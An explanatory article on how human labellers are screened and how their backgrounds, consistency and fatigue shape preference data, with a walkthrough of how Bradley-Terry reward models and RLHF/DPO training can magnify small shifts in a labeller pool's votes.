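Companies keep checking labellers after hiring them, often by mixing known-answer items, tasks whose answers the company has already decided, into the ordinary work. Telus probably uses a similar method for its weekly scores on quality-control tasks. A strict accuracy target leaves little room for labellers who judge by a different standard. GlobalLogic's raters reported a target of 97%. A rater who disagreed with the official answer on one item in 20 would miss that target even without making any careless mistakes, if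 the vendor counted every disagreement as an error.

A company can also give the same task to several labellers and compare each with the majority. In the 2020 summarisation project, between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared set. In a 2022 project on model-written criticism of answers, OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers each. Scoring labellers against the majority needs no answer key, so a researcher's mistake does not become the standard. But the majority comes from people who have passed the entrance test. If the test removed most of the dissenters, the remaining ones will usually be outvoted and get lower scores.

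Removing outliers means dropping people whose ratings or working speed are far from everyone else's. This catches workers who always pick the answer on the left, but it can also remove people who use the harm scale differently or who work slowly because English is their third language.

When a labeller scores low, the company can read their labels and ask them to explain their choices. OpenAI did some of this in its 2020 project, through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. These conversations can reveal an unclear guideline, but they can also teach labellers to give the researchers' answer. OpenAI still dismissed the lowest performers, although excluding labels from workers with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

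### The case for removing inconsistent labellers

Some labels should be discarded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion, and later researchers concluded that such people reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

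Some people who rate AI models give inconsistent scores. One person saw the same exchange, a greeting and a friendly offer of help, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. These inconsistencies are hard to explain as minority viewpoints. At best such labels add noise, and at worst they train a reward model to react to wording.

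The greeting comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The reactor requests come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted borderline cases on which people would disagree, so they aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of intended harm. They treat that disagreement as information about people's values and object to averaging it away.

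Ghafouri and colleagues used the same ratings to argue for filtering. They split the labellers at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They report that removing highly inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. If the people they removed really were answering without an opinion, a company that kept them would be approving harmful material because of noise in the ratings.

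### Inconsistency or dissent?

The most direct way to tell an inconsistent labeller from one who disagrees with other people is to show the same person the same item twice. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical prompt and answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. In another 14, the labeller seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time.

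Repeats like these are good evidence that inconsistency exists, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps. Their broader count for PRISM lists 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of those pairs repeat both the prompt and the answer. A consistent person may rate two different answers to the same question differently.

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. The reactor pair is convincingly equivalent, but another pair is less so. One of its prompts asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, and the other asks for the detailed steps. About 22% of labellers rated those prompts more than 30 points apart, but a careful person could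 well think that detailed steps are riskier.

For four other pairs, a researcher decided which prompt should be rated worse, and labellers who rated the other one more than 15 points higher counted as strongly inconsistent. One pair concerned winning children's trust online, and the expected answer was that targeting under-12s is worse than targeting 14- to 16-year-olds. Most people would probably agree, but the check is in effect a known-answer test, because a labeller who consistently disagrees fails it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reversed ratings could reflect unusual values, and that one researcher set the expected directions.

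The 18.6% figure depends on yet another measure, which involves neither repeats nor matched pairs. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each labeller and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

*inconsistency = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same size from that labeller's ratings*

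A value well below 1 means that the labeller rates prompts on one theme more alike than prompts in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable preference, and a value near 1 as a sign that the preference is weak or absent.

But Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts within a theme were. Suppose two labellers rate five privacy prompts, and random sets of five ratings from either labeller have an average variance of 800 (the numbers are invented). One gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The variance is 50, so the inconsistency score is about 0.06. The other, who may be reading more carefully, gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some of the requests are innocent and others are not. That variance is 800, so the score is 1, the same as for random grouping.

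Labellers with higher inconsistency scores tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. The data fit another explanation equally well: some people think a topic like privacy contains both harmless and harmful requests, rate many of the requests as low in harm, and get a high inconsistency score for drawing the distinction. If so, filtering them out would remove a standard that the stricter labellers don't share.

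Checking the pool's demographics wouldn't reveal the loss. Among the 97 labellers in the analysis, age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. This suggests the filter wouldn't remove a particular demographic group, but two people of the same age, sex and politics can still differ in how readily they call something harmful.

The published figure of 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the *less* consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at 18.6%. The simulation also doesn't include a random half of the labellers for comparison,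 and with so many borderline prompts, removing any 50 people might flip some verdicts.

So the filter behind the 18.6% does not reliably distinguish inconsistency from dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting labellers this way improves a reward model.

Their practical advice is better than their headline measure. For routine labelling, they recommend that 5% to 8% of each person's items be repeats, each shown at least 20 items after the original and preferably in a different session. Each person needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. They calculate that 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 job. They also suggest letting labellers answer "unsure" and reading the flagged work before excluding anyone.

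Asking labellers the same question twice usually catches people who click at random, without excluding dissenters who give the same unpopular answer both times. Someone who has misunderstood the guidelines can also pass by repeating the same mistake. To find these people, a company has to ask labellers how they understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labellers when the stakes are high.

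## Whether a labeller's background changes the labels

A company that screens out dissenting labellers loses their individual opinions. If those labellers tend to share a country, a religion or an age group, it also loses much of that group's standard for judging content. Whether this happens depends on how closely people's judgements follow their backgrounds, which researchers have studied mainly by asking people to rate offensive, toxic or unsafe material.

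### Splitting a rating into its parts

Suppose a labeller rates a joke 4 out of 5 for harm. The joke may be nasty, or people from the labeller's social group may be stricter than others. This labeller may be strict even for that group, or may have reacted oddly to this one joke. Researchers can't separate these explanations from a single rating, but they can if many people rate the same items and each person rates many items.

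The usual tool is a mixed model, also called a multilevel model. The version in Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, slightly condensed, is:

*Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + βxᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ*

- *Hᵢⱼ* is the rating that labeller *i* gives to item *j*.
- *β₀* is the average rating in a reference group.
- *xᵢ* records labeller *i*'s ethnicity, age group and gender as ones and zeros, and *β* holds the gap between each group and the reference group.
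- *uᵢ* is how much higher or lower labeller *i* rates than other people with the same background.
- *vⱼ* is how much higher or lower people rate item *j* than the average item.
- *εᵢⱼ* is the residual, meaning everything else about this one rating, including slips and the labeller's particular reaction to the item.

The model estimates how widely *u*, *v* and *ε* each vary, measured as variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The variances of independent parts add up to the total variance, so a researcher can express each one as a share of that total.

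To test for an effect of background, researchers fit the model without *βxᵢ* and then with it, and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. They also check whether adding *βxᵢ* reduces the variance of *u*, the unexplained differences between individuals, as it should if background explains why some labellers are strict.

### A clear difference that explains little

In an invented example, two equally large groups rate harm on a five-point scale, one averaging 2.9 and the other 3.1. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 3, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.1 squared, or 0.01, to the variance in ratings.

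| Part of the rating | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.64 | 42.7% |
| Group | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Individual labeller | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| Residual | 0.60 | 40.0% |
| Total | 1.50 | 100% |

Background accounts for 0.7% of the total variance in ratings, and for 1.2% of the variance among people rating the same item (0.01 out of 0.86). If one person from each group rates an item, the person from the stricter group will give the higher rating about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

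Yet a study could easily establish that the gap is real. If 200 people from each group rated the same 50 items, the estimated gap would typically be off by about 0.05 points (the standard error) because of who happened to take part. The gap of 0.2 is about four times as large, and chance alone would produce one that big in roughly one study in 10,000. With only 20 people from each group, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

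Differences between individual labellers may matter as much to a company as the gap between groups. Replacing a mixed pool with one drawn entirely from the stricter group would raise the average rating by 0.1. But chance differences in who was hired would typically move the average by about 0.08 with 40 labellers, and by about 0.22 if five people did all the work.

### Evidence that background matters

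A 2022 study of toxic language by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), found that more conservative labellers rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other labellers did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. These differences could largely cancel out when averaged over all the posts, so researchers who looked only at the average might conclude that labellers' politics made no difference.

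Work on chatbot safety often builds on DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. In one part, 104 people rated 350 conversations, with nearly all of them rating every conversation. In the other, 119 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with about 52 ratings per conversation. Saakyan and colleagues analysed the larger part with their mixed model. Adding ethnicity, age and gender to the model improved its fit by more than chance would explain, and reduced the unexplained variance between labellers by 7.4%.

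*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, the largest attempt to cover combinations of labellers' backgrounds. The researchers recruited people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 637 labellers and about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Each person rated about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them.

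Rastogi and colleagues report effect sizes as the probability that someone from one group gives a higher rating than someone from another:

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black labellers rate higher than White labellers | 57% | 53% |
| Women rate higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Generation Z rates higher than Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, even the generational one, which was very close to the 50% expected by chance. If ratings followed a bell curve and the pool were split equally between Black and White raters, the 57% figure would mean that race explained about 1.5% of the variance in ratings. Gender would explain about 0.8% in a pool split equally between women and men.

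The second column also shows that people from different groups gave more similar answers when they estimated other people's reactions than when they reported their own. Asking labellers what the public would find harmful may therefore reduce the effect of background, although labellers can be wrong about the public.

Small differences between individuals can still change a panel's verdict on an image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five labellers from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag for bias between 24 and 28 images that the other panel passed, about 5% or 6% of the 450 images in the bias category.

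### How widely the effect appears

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether such findings hold across datasets. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both demographics and where the labellers came from. Adding demographics improved the statistical model's fit in six of the eight. On average, demographics explained about 5% of the variance between labellers.

That 5% is a share of the variance between labellers, not of the total variance in the ratings. In the worked example above, accounting for the group would cut the variance between labellers by about 4% but explain only 0.7% of the total variance.

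The size of the reduction often did not match its statistical significance. In D3CODE, a dataset with about 4,300 labellers, accounting for demographics reduced the variance between labellers by 0.8%, and the result was highly significant. In NLPositionality, which had about 500 labellers, the reduction was 10.5% but could have been due to chance. Someone counting only significant results would conclude that background mattered in D3CODE but not in NLPositionality.

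Saakyan and colleagues also tested culture by assigning labellers to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Adding the zones improved the predictions in six datasets, even after the model had accounted for demographics. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because its labellers lived only in Britain and the United States.

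### How much disagreement it explains

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated more directly how much of labellers' disagreement about the same item each demographic category explained. No single category explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness) or 6.2% in D3CODE. Combinations of categories might explain more.

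In a comparison of pairs of labellers, the two people gave the same verdict on an item between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. A company therefore learns very little about whether two labellers will agree from knowing that both are women or both are over 50.

Individual habits can account for much more. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Stable differences between the raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and their particular reactions to individual items for another 22.9%. The study had only three raters and a task unrelated to safety, so its figures can't replace the missing ones on harm ratings. But they show that much of what a simpler statistical model would treat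 as noise can be one person's consistent reaction to one kind of item.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn how labellers' backgrounds relate to their judgements. They combined five datasets, including the smaller part of DICES, for a total of 2,614 labellers and about 147,000 ratings. They trained versions of Llama 3 to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the labeller's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

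Demographics improved the predictions when the test used new texts but labellers the model had already seen. The labellers' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers made little difference. For labellers the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the first result by looking at unusual profiles. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. In line with this explanation, demographics helped most with people whose profile was unique and gave no consistent improvement for people with common profiles.

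This is good evidence that a demographic profile can't stand in for a particular person, but weaker evidence that groups have the same average. Orlikowski and colleagues scored the model on whether it predicted each person's exact answer. In the worked example, learning someone's group would change the best guess from 3 to either 2.9 or 3.1, which both round to 3, so a real group difference could fail to show up in the scores.

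Wang and colleagues make a similar argument with averages. If the part of a rating that background can't explain has variance σ², averaging *n* people's ratings reduces that variance to σ²/*n* but doesn't shrink the gap between groups. In the worked example, comparing one person from each group on one item would typically give an error of 1.3 points, far more than the gap of 0.2. With 100 people from each group, the error would fall to 0.13.

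Wang and colleagues' results fit this argument. Adding demographic profiles made their models slightly less accurate at predicting individuals' answers, but better at estimating what share of a group, or of everyone, would call a text offensive. Some of this improvement may come simply from more varied answers. A model given only the text tends to produce the same yes-or-no answer for every labeller, while a model that also receives profiles varies its answers. When people are divided, averaging varied answers tends to give a better estimate, even if the model has assigned the answers to the wrong people.

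### When a few people supply many ratings

Some older findings of group differences may come from the statistical mistake of treating one person's ratings of 50 items as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The ratings are not independent, because if the person is unusually strict, all 50 will be high.

In the worked example, 40 people rating 50 items each produce 2,000 ratings. An analysis that leaves out the individual labeller, *uᵢ*, treats these as 2,000 separate opinions and gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the group gap, so the gap of 0.2 looks far too large to be chance. The correct standard error is about 0.16.

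Maurer and colleagues found this problem in real data when they repeated the original analysis of the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, in which 262 people rated 1,500 comments. The original model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual labellers. Once Maurer and colleagues allowed for both, no demographic effect remained significant.

| Group in POPQUORN, compared with its reference group | Gap and standard error without individual labellers | Gap and standard error with them |
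|---|---|---|
| Black labellers | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
| Labellers aged 60 to 64 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.18 |

The estimated gaps barely changed, but the uncertainty more than tripled, so the new analysis does not rule out an effect of background. For Black labellers, the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of half a point on a five-point scale. A dataset with 262 people is too small to distinguish between these possibilities, and OpenAI's pool of about 40 was smaller still.

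### The items matter

On some questions labellers all agree, so there is no difference in the labels for their backgrounds to explain. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland is about to end and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait.

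In another dilemma, about a colleague spreading lies, eight of the ten preferred an immediate confrontation. Background might have influenced the other two, but ten answers are too few to tell. If five of the ten were women, one woman changing her mind would move women's support for confrontation by 20 percentage points. The study's main analysis pools the ten answers to measure how divided people are, without accounting for which groups they belong to.

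Dataset designers often choose items that people are likely to disagree about. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier judgements had split. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but groups should differ on a smaller share of images in a random sample of a model's output.

Labellers from different cultures disagree sharply about some items. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of an angry comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. None of the eight labellers from countries with secular values called it offensive, but all five from countries with more traditional values did. They picked this example to illustrate the point, so it isn't evidence of how often such splits happen.

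To estimate how often a labeller's cultural background changes safety labels, one study sorted countries into four quadrants using two scales from the World Values Survey, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. It classed an item as culturally sensitive if the labels made it more likely than not that most people in exactly one quadrant would judge the item unsafe. About 10% of items met this test in most of the datasets. In the larger part of the DICES dataset, 13% did, or 130 conversations. For 107 of these, only labellers from the quadrant with traditional and survival values flagged the conversation as unsafe.

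The 10% figure depends on a lenient threshold. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, it fell to about 3%. Their method also allows quadrants with as few as three labellers. With two quadrants of three, an item qualifies if two people in one quadrant call it unsafe and nobody in the other does. If 30% of people in both quadrants would call an item unsafe, it would qualify by chance about 17% of the time. Most items in these datasets had many more labellers, which makes such chance results less common. But when people are evenly divided on an item, even large groups can have opposite majorities by chance.

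### Combinations and attitudes

Broad categories can hide differences within them. Rastogi and colleagues measured how cohesive each group was by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A score of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Generation Z as a whole scored 1.04 and Black labellers 1.12, but Black members of Generation Z scored 1.39 and Black members of Generation X only 1.06. A company that recruited a few older Black labellers to represent Black users could miss the view that younger ones share.

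Dividing labellers into finer groups soon makes each group small. The score of 1.39 comes from roughly 40 people, even in a dataset built for this purpose. Maurer and colleagues tested how well such detailed findings hold up by randomly splitting D3CODE's labellers into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had rated the same items, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, labellers from Egypt reacted differently to abusive words in one half but not in the other.

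Attitudes often predict ratings better than demographic categories. In both halves of D3CODE, how much people valued protecting the vulnerable from harm was the only personal characteristic with a reliable effect of its own. In a separate dataset of 3,556 social media comments rated for hate speech, neither age nor politics had a reliable effect alone, but the combination did. Older people tended to give lower ratings than younger people among conservatives, and higher ratings among liberals. This could partly explain why studies find different effects of age, since the average effect would depend on how many liberals and conservatives each study recruited.

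In a third dataset, the best predictors of labellers' toxicity ratings were whether they minded seeing a comment and whether they thought a site should remove it, probably because these judgments are nearly the same as rating toxicity. They are of little use in recruiting, since a company would have to show candidates the items first.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Average differences between demographic groups are small and can usually be detected only in large datasets. They are larger for certain items and certain combinations of groups. For most individual ratings, a labeller's own habits and attitudes matter far more than demographic category. A company can correct the average differences by balancing its pool by age, gender and ethnicity, but it shouldn't expect this to reproduce the full range of opinion. Most of the evidence comes from ratings of offensive or harmful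 material, and much less comes from the comparisons of ordinary answers that make up a large part of preference data.

### Expertise

A labeller's training is also part of their background, and its effect is hard to separate from the rest. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image in DIVE, and a majority called the image unsafe in 24% of cases. They missed many harmful images that the diverse pool identified, especially in the bias category. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that standard safety evaluations miss harms that diverse labellers can find.

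The way Rastogi and colleagues chose the images makes the trained raters look worse than they probably are. Each image had six votes, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images whose votes split three to three, which meant favouring images that three of the five trained raters had passed.

The two groups also answered different questions. The diverse pool scored harm to themselves and harm to others, while the trained raters applied a policy. Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, which pushes that pool towards finding harm. They acknowledge that they can't separate policy knowledge from lived experience, and the trained raters' demographics are unknown. A fair test would train only some people from each demographic group, then ask everyone the same question about randomly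 chosen images.

### Fatigue and mood

The same person may also judge differently at the start of the day than after six hours of violent material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a hypothesis about such changes, which is still untested. In the standard model of preference comparisons, the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. They let those scores depend on the labeller's state, so the reward model learns the average over all the states in which people worked. Suppose rested labellers choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and strained labellers choose it 70% of the time (the numbers are invented). If strained labellers supply 30% of the labels, the reward model learns a preference of 56%.

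The mixed model could miss such a change entirely. If one labeller is tired for an afternoon, the effect goes into the residual. If a labeller is exhausted throughout the project, the effect looks like a personal habit and goes into *uᵢ*. If the whole pool is exhausted, the effect goes into the baseline, *β₀*, and looks like a property of the items. Checking whether labellers agree wouldn't catch this either, because all their ratings would have shifted in the same direction.

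Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways psychological strain could affect preference data. Labellers might carry it over from safety work to ordinary comparisons, or the material they are comparing might distress them. They set out five testable predictions, with thresholds for effect size. But public datasets rarely record how long people had been working, when they took breaks or what they had seen earlier, and some don't identify labellers reliably. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who rank answers.

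A company could test part of the idea with records it already has. If it repeats items to check consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, it could have labellers judge some of the same items before and after long runs of distressing work. If many labellers' answers shifted in the same direction, and shifted less after equally long runs of harmless work, that would be the first real evidence that distressing material changes what labellers prefer.

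## How labellers' judgements reach a model's behaviour

Average differences between groups of labellers are mostly small, but training can either cancel them out or make them large enough to matter to users. The standard mathematics of preference training helps predict which will happen.

### One score for a mixed pool

To turn preference comparisons into a reward model's scores, written *r*, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

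*P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))*

The predicted share of comparisons each answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If answer 1 scores 1 point higher, it wins 73% of comparisons, and if it scores 3 points higher, it wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. If answer 1 wins a share *p* of its comparisons with answer 2, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds.

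The formula has no term for who made the choice, so it treats a mixed pool like one person who keeps changing their mind. In the accent-joke example, let answer 1 be the joke about the accent and answer 2 a joke about the region's weather. Group A mildly prefers the accent joke and picks it with probability 0.6. Group B, many of whom have the accent, picks it with probability 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.) In a pool with 70% from group A and 30% from group B, the accent joke wins this share of comparisons:

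*0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435*

The reward model therefore learns to score the accent joke about 0.26 lower than the weather joke. If screening for agreement has shifted the pool to 89% and 11%, the accent joke wins 54% of comparisons, and the model learns to score it about 0.16 higher.

Neither gap matches the preferences of either group. A reward model trained only on group A would learn a gap of +0.41, and one trained only on group B would learn −2.94. The comparisons also record which joke people chose, but not how much they disliked the other one. If group B came to loathe the accent joke and picked it only once in 1,000 times, its gap would fall from −2.9 to −6.9, but the joke's share of the 70/30 pool's votes would fall only from 43.5% to 42%.

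### How training magnifies the gap

In the last stage of RLHF, training maximises:

*average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model*

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The exact solution is:

*new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(r/β) ÷ Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model starts equally likely to give either joke, the new odds are e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the formula multiplies the gap by ten before converting it to a probability. The resulting model tells the accent joke about 7% of the time with the 70/30 pool and about 83% of the time with the 89/11 pool. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same solution, so DPO gives the same result here.

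A change of about 10 percentage points in the pool's vote shifts the model's behaviour by 76 points. The magnification comes entirely from β. If β were 1, the model would match the pool's split and tell the accent joke 43.5% or 54% of the time.

This happens only on items where the pool is close to a tie:

| Chance of choosing answer 1, group A and group B | Pool's vote, 70/30 | Pool's vote, 89/11 | Model gives answer 1, 70/30 | Model gives answer 1, 89/11 |
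|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% | 43.5% | 54% | 7% | 83% |
| 90% and 35% | 73.5% | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% and 5% | 22.5% | 27% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The groups disagree as much in the second row as in the first, and the pool's vote shifts by the same amount. But a model changes its usual answer only when the vote crosses 50%. In the second row, answer 1 was already well ahead, so the model gives it nearly every time with either pool.

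Groups A and B differ by 55 percentage points on the accent joke, far more than demographic groups usually do. If they differed by 5 points, the same change in the pool would move the vote by about 1 point. Even on an almost exactly tied item, the model's use of answer 1 would rise only from about 45% to 54%. So how much a skewed pool affects a company's model depends on how many items are nearly tied and how much the groups differ on them, and outsiders can't see either of these.

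Real training also differs from the formula because it usually stops before reaching the exact solution, and because a reward model estimates each score partly from similar comparisons. Chance can affect the result too, since 100 independent comparisons of the two jokes by the 70/30 pool would still favour the accent joke about 8% of the time.

### Training on one group at a time

Ali and colleagues came close to the ideal test, in which identical models are trained on judgements from different pools of labellers. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale for each. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

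All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, or to focus on empathy or equality. Raters gave differing scores in about 85% of cases. About a fifth of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic.

In a summary published in March 2026, Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. In the regression behind this figure, men had 18% lower *odds* of giving a higher toxicity rating. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men agreed. The summary also gives the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity, and the correct one is 27.1%.

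| Comparison | Difference in odds | If the second group's figure were 40%, the first group's would be |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, toxicity | 18% lower | 35% |
| Men and women, stereotypical bias | 21% lower | 35% |
| Conservatives and liberals, emotional awareness | 27% higher | 46% |
| Black and White raters, emotional awareness | 44% higher | 49% |
| Black and White raters, sensitivity | 58% higher | 51% |

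Most of these differences are probably real. The regressions tested 70 demographic differences, so three or four should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Seven passed it, all at about the 1% level or better.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White raters with Black raters. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

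Averaged over the seven models, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than after training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters' than with Black raters'. Each of these two differences means that about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. Each effect was limited to the quality the raters judged. For instance, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed no detectable difference in emotional awareness.

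These comparisons are between extremes, such as an all-women pool and an all-men pool. If the effect on toxicity is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 50% to 60% would lower the toxicity score by about 0.0035. The change could be much larger on individual near-ties.

### Other explanations for the group effects

In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated responses as more toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. Liberals and White raters gave lower marks for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored higher on it. Ali and colleagues conclude that the groups differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality. But the groups might share an idea of a good answer and differ only in how strictly they score. If so, a company could get a similar effect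 by giving its existing labellers stricter guidelines.

Strictness alone should have had little effect on DPO, though, because DPO trains on pairs in which one answer has a better rating than the other. If one group marked every answer a point higher, the order would stay the same, and so would the trained model. The groups' models may have differed because the groups ranked some answers differently, or because lenient raters gave more answers the same top mark. How the researchers turned single ratings into pairs could also have mattered, but they describe this step too briefly to tell.

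Because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, the study can't show whether a lower-scoring model is worse by everyone's standards. Black raters were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings might seem more aware to Black users but get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time. Random scoring errors would make real differences between models look smaller, while a bias towards a particular style of sympathy could create a difference that users wouldn't notice. Having people from each group rate both models would show which explanation is right.

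Chance differences between the raters are harder to rule out. Only 138 Black people took part, and each rater saw five answers drawn at random from 1,761. Each side of the comparison by ethnicity therefore had at most 690 ratings, and the two groups probably rated mostly different answers. The researchers found similar effects across seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings, so the agreement is weak evidence that another 138 Black raters would have had the same effect. The researchers could have split the White raters at random and trained a model on each half's ratings. If those models had differed by 0.03, the difference of 0.046 between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings would be much weaker evidence that ethnicity mattered.

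The models were small, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all were "uncensored" versions, meant to refuse fewer requests. Two of the seven scored about 24% on a general-knowledge test, roughly the same as random guessing. A commercial model that rarely gives toxic answers has less room to improve, so the same ratings might change it less. But larger models could be better at picking up subtle differences between groups, and the study can't show which effect would be stronger.

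### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Companies often reduce several people's ratings to one label before training. To test whether this matters, Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

| Method | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
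| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among labellers is useful information, and that majority voting suppresses minority views and weakens training.

Keeping every rating also gives the model more to learn from. The 1,761 answers received 5,475 toxicity ratings. Keeping only unanimous verdicts would have left roughly 260 answers, and that small number alone may explain the weak result. The researchers don't report how many training pairs each method produced.

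Averaging gives each answer only one label but did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels can't fully explain the results. This also undercuts the claim about disagreement, because averaging discards disagreement too. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, as do three ratings of 3. Averaging does, however, give every rater some influence on the label.

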